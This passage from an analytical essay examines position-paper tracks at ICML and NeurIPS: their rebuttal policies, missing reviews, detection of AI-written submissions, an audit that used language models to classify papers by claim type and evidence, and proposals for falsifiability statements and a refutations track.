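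After the decisions, NeurIPS added another reason, citing research showing that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to "peer review bullying". The chairs also stressed that they and the area chairs had read and considered the survey responses, including authors' plans for revising their papers. A separate adjudication process handled possible reviewer misconduct and was not meant to change scores. Authors could therefore send information to the decision-makers, but could not ask a reviewer a question or learn whether an answer had satisfied the reviewer.

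The argument about experiments is weak because a reader can misunderstand a premise as easily as an experiment. Suppose a paper argues that conferences should reject work whose authors do not document their training data. A reviewer who takes this as a ban on data gathered from the web might object that nobody could then train a large language model. The authors could explain in one sentence that they never proposed a ban. In an experimental paper, they might be able to point to a number in a table that the reviewer had missed, but here they can only point to wording that the reviewer has already misread. The audit by Yang and colleagues also found that many position papers contain measurements, so the premise that there are no experimental details to clarify is often false.

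Public debate is a poor substitute for a reply during review. Authors who defend a paper under their own names before the decision give up the anonymity that double-blind review depends on. If they wait until after the decision, they may persuade other readers but not the people who rejected the paper.

The worry about bullying is more serious, but it applies to every track, so it does not explain why only position papers should lose their rebuttals. One could argue that reviewers face worse pressure when the dispute is about values, because a reply can turn into a demand that the reviewer agree. But ICML requires a position to be "defendable against credible alternatives", and a reviewer who has raised a strong objection learns a good deal about whether the position meets that requirement from the authors' attempt to answer it.

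Authors told NeurIPS they were frustrated that they could not discuss possible changes with reviewers. NeurIPS restored the discussion for 2026 and scheduled it for 27 July to 3 August. The chairs said adjudication had been "noisy" but had helped identify some cases of misconduct that the ordinary discussion might have missed.

A rebuttal does little good if the reviewer ignores it. In 2025 ICML asked area chairs to treat an unacknowledged rebuttal as a sign that the reviewer had not read it, and to consider giving that review less weight. In 2026 ICML required reviewers to acknowledge rebuttals by 3 April.

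Jaeho Kim won an award for an ICML 2025 position paper on the problems of conference reviewing. In AIhub's *ICML2025 outstanding position paper interview with Jaeho Kim* (2025), Kim proposes that authors first see only a review's summary, strengths and questions, and report whether the reviewer has understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and ratings only after that. Kim argues that authors can quickly tell when a reviewer has not engaged with their work, and that they would judge this more fairly before they knew the verdict.

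The proposal is for reviewing in general, but it would suit position papers well because the author and reviewer would have to agree on what the position is before arguing about whether the paper supports it. An author could still abuse it by dismissing an accurate but unflattering summary.

### Missing reviews and machine-written papers

Some of the problems at NeurIPS came from missing reviews, not from the difficulty of judging arguments. Any track can have this problem, and better criteria would not have solved it. According to NeurIPS, around 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive in 2025. The organisers had to find many emergency reviewers to give every paper at least three reviews, and the date for decisions slipped from 18 to 25 September. Some rejected authors missed the deadline to submit elsewhere.

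The two kinds of problem partly overlap. NeurIPS blamed the shortage partly on the novel format and on uncertainty about what it expected of reviewers, as well as on people who dropped out. Some reviewers may have put the work off because they did not know how to do it, though the chairs don't give figures for this. The chairs concluded that they should recruit more reviewers than they needed and give much clearer guidance, with examples. For 2026, NeurIPS also decided to penalise late reviewers in every track. Someone who fails to review a position paper on time can expect the conference to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even in the main track. This gives reviewers a strong reason to submit on time, but it may not make their reviews more thoughtful.

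Machine-written text became a much larger problem in the track's second year. In 2026 NeurIPS allowed the use of AI in position papers only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes to the text. The organisers ran about 970 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers, compared with 2.1% of a sample from the conference's evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers repeated the analysis with shorter passages, so that a small amount of AI text was less likely to get a whole section flagged. They then desk-rejected 178 papers and, for another 123, requested evidence, such as a version history, that people had done the substantive work.

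The organisers had tested the detector on short extracts from ten older papers. It flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading, but flagged passages that a model had written from a one-sentence plan. This is a small sample to justify rejecting 178 papers, though the organisers also cited other audits of the detector. For more than half of the rejections, they relied on additional evidence, such as an author's declaration that they had not used AI.

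NeurIPS attributed the high rate partly to a general rise in AI writing and partly to something specific to the position track, which it did not identify. One likely cause is that position papers need no experiments, so a language model can write an entire submission. The chairs' main objection was that generated text is "often slick" but can depart from what its authors meant, which leaves the checking to reviewers. This is also a problem for ICML, whose review form rates clarity of argument separately, because clear prose is now much weaker evidence than it was that the authors thought their argument through.

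## Do review scores reflect the evidence behind an argument?

ICML asks for evidence "where appropriate", but Yang and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of evidence in position papers and their review scores in the 2025 position tracks at ICML and NeurIPS. Theirs appears to be the only study of position-paper reviews so far. It doesn't show that reviewers ignored evidence, because most rejected papers are missing from it and it measures something different from what ICML asks reviewers to judge.

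### How the audit worked

Yang and colleagues collected all 191 position papers that had a readable PDF and at least one complete review on OpenReview, the site that hosts both conferences' reviews. Google's Gemini 3 Pro classified each paper three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

Gemini first had to choose the paper's main type of claim:

- normative: the community should pursue a new direction
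- reformist: the community should change an existing practice, such as its use of a benchmark that has become too easy
- descriptive: the field is in a certain state, with no claim about what to do
- predictive: the field is heading somewhere, in a way that later events could disprove

Reformist papers also say what people ought to do, so "new-direction papers" and "reform papers" are clearer names for the first two types.

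Gemini also scored how closely each paper's argument was tied to a dataset, measurement or experiment. Yang and colleagues call this "artifact coupling", but "evidence score" is easier to remember.

| Evidence score | What the paper does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only argues |
| 1 | Mentions existing results in passing |
| 2 | Re-analyses or seriously criticises an existing benchmark or dataset |
| 3 | Proposes a specific experiment but does not run it |
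| 4 | Carries out a study that the argument depends on |
| 5 | Releases a dataset, benchmark, model or tool that others can use |

### What the scores showed

| | ICML | NeurIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 96 | 95 | 191 |
| Accepted | 73 | 40 | 113 |
| Rejected | 23 | 55 | 78 |
| Reform papers | 79.2% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| New-direction papers | 11.5% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Main evidence is the authors' own study | 46.9% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
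| No dataset, measurement or experiment | 10.4% | 14.7% | 12.6% |
| Rank correlation of evidence score and rating | 0.067 | −0.028 | 0.042 |

For ICML, the rank correlation between papers' evidence and reviewers' average ratings is 0.067, which is small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.51). Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, and at 0, a paper's rank on evidence does not help predict its rank on ratings.

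ICML's decisions are a slightly stronger sign that evidence helped, though this too could be chance (p = 0.09). Yang and colleagues' test statistic implies that a randomly chosen accepted paper would score higher on evidence than a randomly chosen rejected one about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. At NeurIPS the figure was about 43%, so rejected papers did slightly better there.

The type of claim made little difference to ratings. New-direction papers averaged 0.25 points more than reform papers on NeurIPS's ten-point scale and only 0.02 points more on ICML's five-point scale. Pooling the raw ratings would have given new-direction papers a significant apparent advantage, because two-thirds of them came from NeurIPS, where the scale goes higher. The researchers doubled the ICML ratings before pooling, which removed that advantage.

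Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position. Gemini could produce such an observation for every paper, but this is weak evidence about the papers, since a language model can nearly always produce one.

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

The ICML (2025) fact sheet lists 73 position papers, so the audit covers all the accepted ones. Rejected papers are public only if their authors agree. If the position track accepted papers at the main track's rate of 27%, ICML would have rejected about 200, and the audit includes roughly one in nine of them. NeurIPS rejected 456 papers after review, and the audit includes about one in eight of those.

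The missing papers probably include many of the worst-argued ones. If reviewers gave low ratings to papers with hardly any evidence, and the authors then kept those papers private, the correlation among the remaining papers would be lower than the correlation among all submissions.

The evidence score is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reclassify every paper, and its evidence score matched Gemini's only half the time. Claude could see Gemini's answers, so two independent readings would probably agree even less. One person labelled the papers without seeing either model's answers, but labelled only their claim type.

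Yang and colleagues argue that these errors could not have hidden a meaningful correlation, because the one they found is so close to zero. But random errors push correlations towards zero, so they could have helped produce that result. Still, even if errors had halved ICML's correlation, the true figure would be only about 0.13. The small sample is a bigger concern, because with 96 papers, a result of 0.067 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

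Reviewers' ratings are noisy too. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) cites NeurIPS studies in which 16–23% of papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on who reviewed them. Those studies predate the position track, but there is no obvious reason for reviewers to agree more about arguments than about experiments.

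The most serious problem is that the evidence score measures the type of evidence a paper offers rather than how well it supports the position. A paper gets a 5 for releasing a dataset, even if the dataset does little to show that the position is right. A paper that proposes an experiment without running it scores higher than one that reports results from re-analysing an existing benchmark. The scale has no obvious place for a paper that relies on other people's published studies.

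ICML's support criterion covers reasoning as well as evidence. A reviewer who gave top marks to a tightly reasoned paper with no data would be following ICML's instructions but would lower the correlation between ratings and evidence. The audit also uses overall ratings, which depend on significance and discussion potential as well as support. Reviewers may have overlooked evidence, or they may have rightly refused to accept a measurement in place of an argument. ICML's 2026 form rates support separately, so researchers could test this more directly if they had those ratings.

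### Why so many papers propose reforms

The finding that most papers propose reforms is more secure. The human annotator agreed with Gemini on 81% of the claim types, but answering "reformist" every time would have produced 75% agreement. Still, even if every disagreement moved a paper out of the reform category, about 56% of the papers would remain in it.

In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe reform papers as proposing to adjust or improve an existing practice, but their instructions to Gemini were broader, covering any paper that proposed "a specific method, practice, or institutional change". A call for a new international body to inspect AI systems would fit that description without criticizing anything machine learning researchers do. The 74.9% figure therefore probably overstates how many papers are critiques.

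Gemini also classified eight influential older papers and labelled none of them new-direction papers. It even labelled "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose list of problems shaped much of the later safety research, as reformist. Yang and colleagues accept that claim type is a weak guide to whether a paper sets a new direction. They think it matters more that influential papers tend to give other researchers something new to build on, while the position papers mostly measure or criticise what already exists.

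Yang and colleagues chose the influential papers by hand, and most of these papers report technical advances that would belong in the main track. The audit also can't count much of what they say is missing. They list measurement protocols, benchmark proposals and audit templates as examples of useful new objects, but Gemini had no separate category for any of these. One accepted ICML paper, on comparing models with people, mentions a reporting checklist in its title, and Gemini had to classify it as something else.

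Yang and colleagues explain the number of reform papers mainly by arguing that reviewers favour claims they can check, such as a flaw in a benchmark, over claims about what the field should prioritise. If so, reform papers should get higher ratings, but they don't. The explanation could still be right if authors submit only unusually strong new-direction papers, or if the weak ones are among the missing rejections.

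Yang and colleagues also argue that a critique with measurements gives a junior researcher a definite result to cite, while a hiring committee may dismiss a proposed direction as speculation. This career incentive seems plausible, and it would affect what people write even if reviewers were perfectly fair.

The vague standards they criticize in the 2026 NeurIPS call are a less convincing explanation. The call appeared after reviewers had assessed all 191 papers, so it can't have shaped the 2025 pattern at either conference, and it never applied to ICML.

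### Can evidence refute a "should"?

ICML's 2026 call requires positions to be falsifiable, so the difference between checking a benchmark and setting a priority matters there too. No experiment can directly show whether a field should prioritise something, but most such claims depend partly on facts.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers focus too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risks, and should do more to protect meaningful work. ICML gave Hazra and colleagues an Outstanding Position Paper award for it in 2025. The core of their case can be reconstructed as four premises:

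| Premise | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is reducing demand for some kinds of human work | Factual | Demand falls just as fast for work that AI cannot do |
| AI safety researchers pay relatively little attention to this | Factual | A count shows that many safety papers already cover it |
| More attention from them would help workers | Factual, but about the future | Similar research in the past made no difference |
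| Protecting meaningful work matters enough to take priority over some other safety problems | Value | No observation, only argument |

To support their first premise, Hazra and colleagues cite a study which found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for manual jobs after ChatGPT appeared. If later research showed that the fall was temporary or had another cause, their position would lose some support, but not all, because they describe several other risks, including harm to students' learning.

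A reader who accepts all three factual premises could still reject the conclusion if they think safety researchers should concentrate on preventing AI-assisted pandemics. More data on job posts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh widespread harm to livelihoods against a small chance of mass death.

A reviewer can still test the value premise by asking whether the authors apply it consistently. If they would not call the loss of these jobs a safety problem when ordinary software caused it, they need to explain what is different about AI. The reviewer can also ask why they value work. Hazra and colleagues appeal both to income and to dignity and a sense of agency. Evidence that displaced workers earn just as much elsewhere would matter a great deal for the first reason but less for the second.

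If ICML means that an observation must be able to refute the position itself, the requirement would exclude most papers from a track meant for claims about what should be done. A more sensible reading is that the factual premises must be specific enough to be shown wrong, and that showing them wrong must weaken the position. Reviewers would then judge the value premises by argument, as the support criterion already allows. The call doesn't say which reading ICML intends.

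The narrower reading would still exclude some bad papers, because vagueness is often what prevents refutation. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Carlini complained that its inventors called it private "without ever saying what that means", so nobody could write a paper that broke it. A position paper that urges the community to "take fairness more seriously" has the same fault, because readers can't tell what would count as doing so or whether researchers already do.

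### The proposed remedies

Yang and colleagues propose that authors add a sentence to the introduction saying what observation or experiment would undermine their central claim. If the sentence was missing or empty, the organisers would ask for a revision rather than desk-reject the paper.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, already applies a similar rule to factual claims. It requires developers to state what results could have significantly changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered their interpretation in advance. This works because developers only have to say whether a model is above or below a risk threshold, and the threshold already reflects a judgement about how much risk is too much.

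Authors of position papers would have to set their own thresholds. Hazra and colleagues could write, for example, that they would drop their recommendation if most displaced freelancers found equally good work within a year. That would help reviewers a lot. But if a position rests mainly on a value, the rule would push its authors to name a fact they don't think is decisive. It would be better to let authors name either an observation or the value a reader would have to reject.

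Yang and colleagues also want authors to state their claim type when they submit. Reviewers would see the answer, but the organisers would not use it to filter papers. This would take almost no effort and would show whether authors classify their papers the way Gemini did. It would also make it easier to apply the separate criteria they propose for reforms and new directions. Finally, they want the organisers to state in the call that new directions, falsifiable predictions and papers that give others something new to build on are particularly welcome.

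They answer three objections to this programme. One is that critique has to come first. They reply that there is already plenty of critique and that new directions may not follow without prompting. But their data cover a single year, so the data can't show whether new directions would have followed anyway.

Another objection is that sorting papers into types creates an artificial gap, since many papers both criticise and propose. Yang and colleagues reply that few papers centre on a new object for others to use, whatever their claim type. This reply depends on Gemini's categories for such objects, which leave out benchmark proposals and audit templates. Claude agreed with Gemini's choice of category only 60% of the time, even though it could see that choice.

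The last objection is that machine learning advances by refining things that work, and that asking for new directions would bring in speculative essays nobody can act on. Yang and colleagues want new-direction papers to meet the same standard of evidence as critiques, and suggest that even a toy implementation could be enough. This is a good answer for technical proposals, but it is much less clear what a toy implementation of Hazra and colleagues' position would be.

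Asking for more new directions seems reasonable because both conferences say they want papers about what the field should do next. The audit adds little support for this request.

### A separate track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, think critiques are too hard to publish, and want conferences to create a track for papers that challenge earlier research. They argue that main-track reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and sometimes have ties to it. Their evidence is individual cases and, as they acknowledge, some anecdotes. In one case, an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that condensing a dataset helped protect privacy, and Carlini and colleagues replied that the method did no better than a naive alternative.

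Both complaints could be true. If critiques are unwelcome in the main track, some researchers may submit them to the position track instead, which would help explain why reform papers dominate there. Nobody has tested this.

A refutations track would take only some of these papers. "Model collapse does not mean what you think", by Schaeffer, Kazdan and two others, would fit because it challenges a particular set of published findings. NeurIPS rejected it from its 2025 position track. ICML accepted "Graph matching systems deserve better benchmarks" that year, but its title criticises a general practice, so it would not fit a refutations track.

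Schaeffer and colleagues also answer objections, including that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions and that some refutations would themselves be wrong. They would require critiques to be rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and would judge significance partly by how influential the criticised work is. They would also let the criticised authors respond during review.

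Position tracks could adopt that last idea without creating a new track. When a paper attacks a particular benchmark, an area chair could ask one of the benchmark's maintainers whether the paper describes it fairly. The maintainer would quickly spot a strawman, but should not get a vote because they would have an interest in defending the benchmark.
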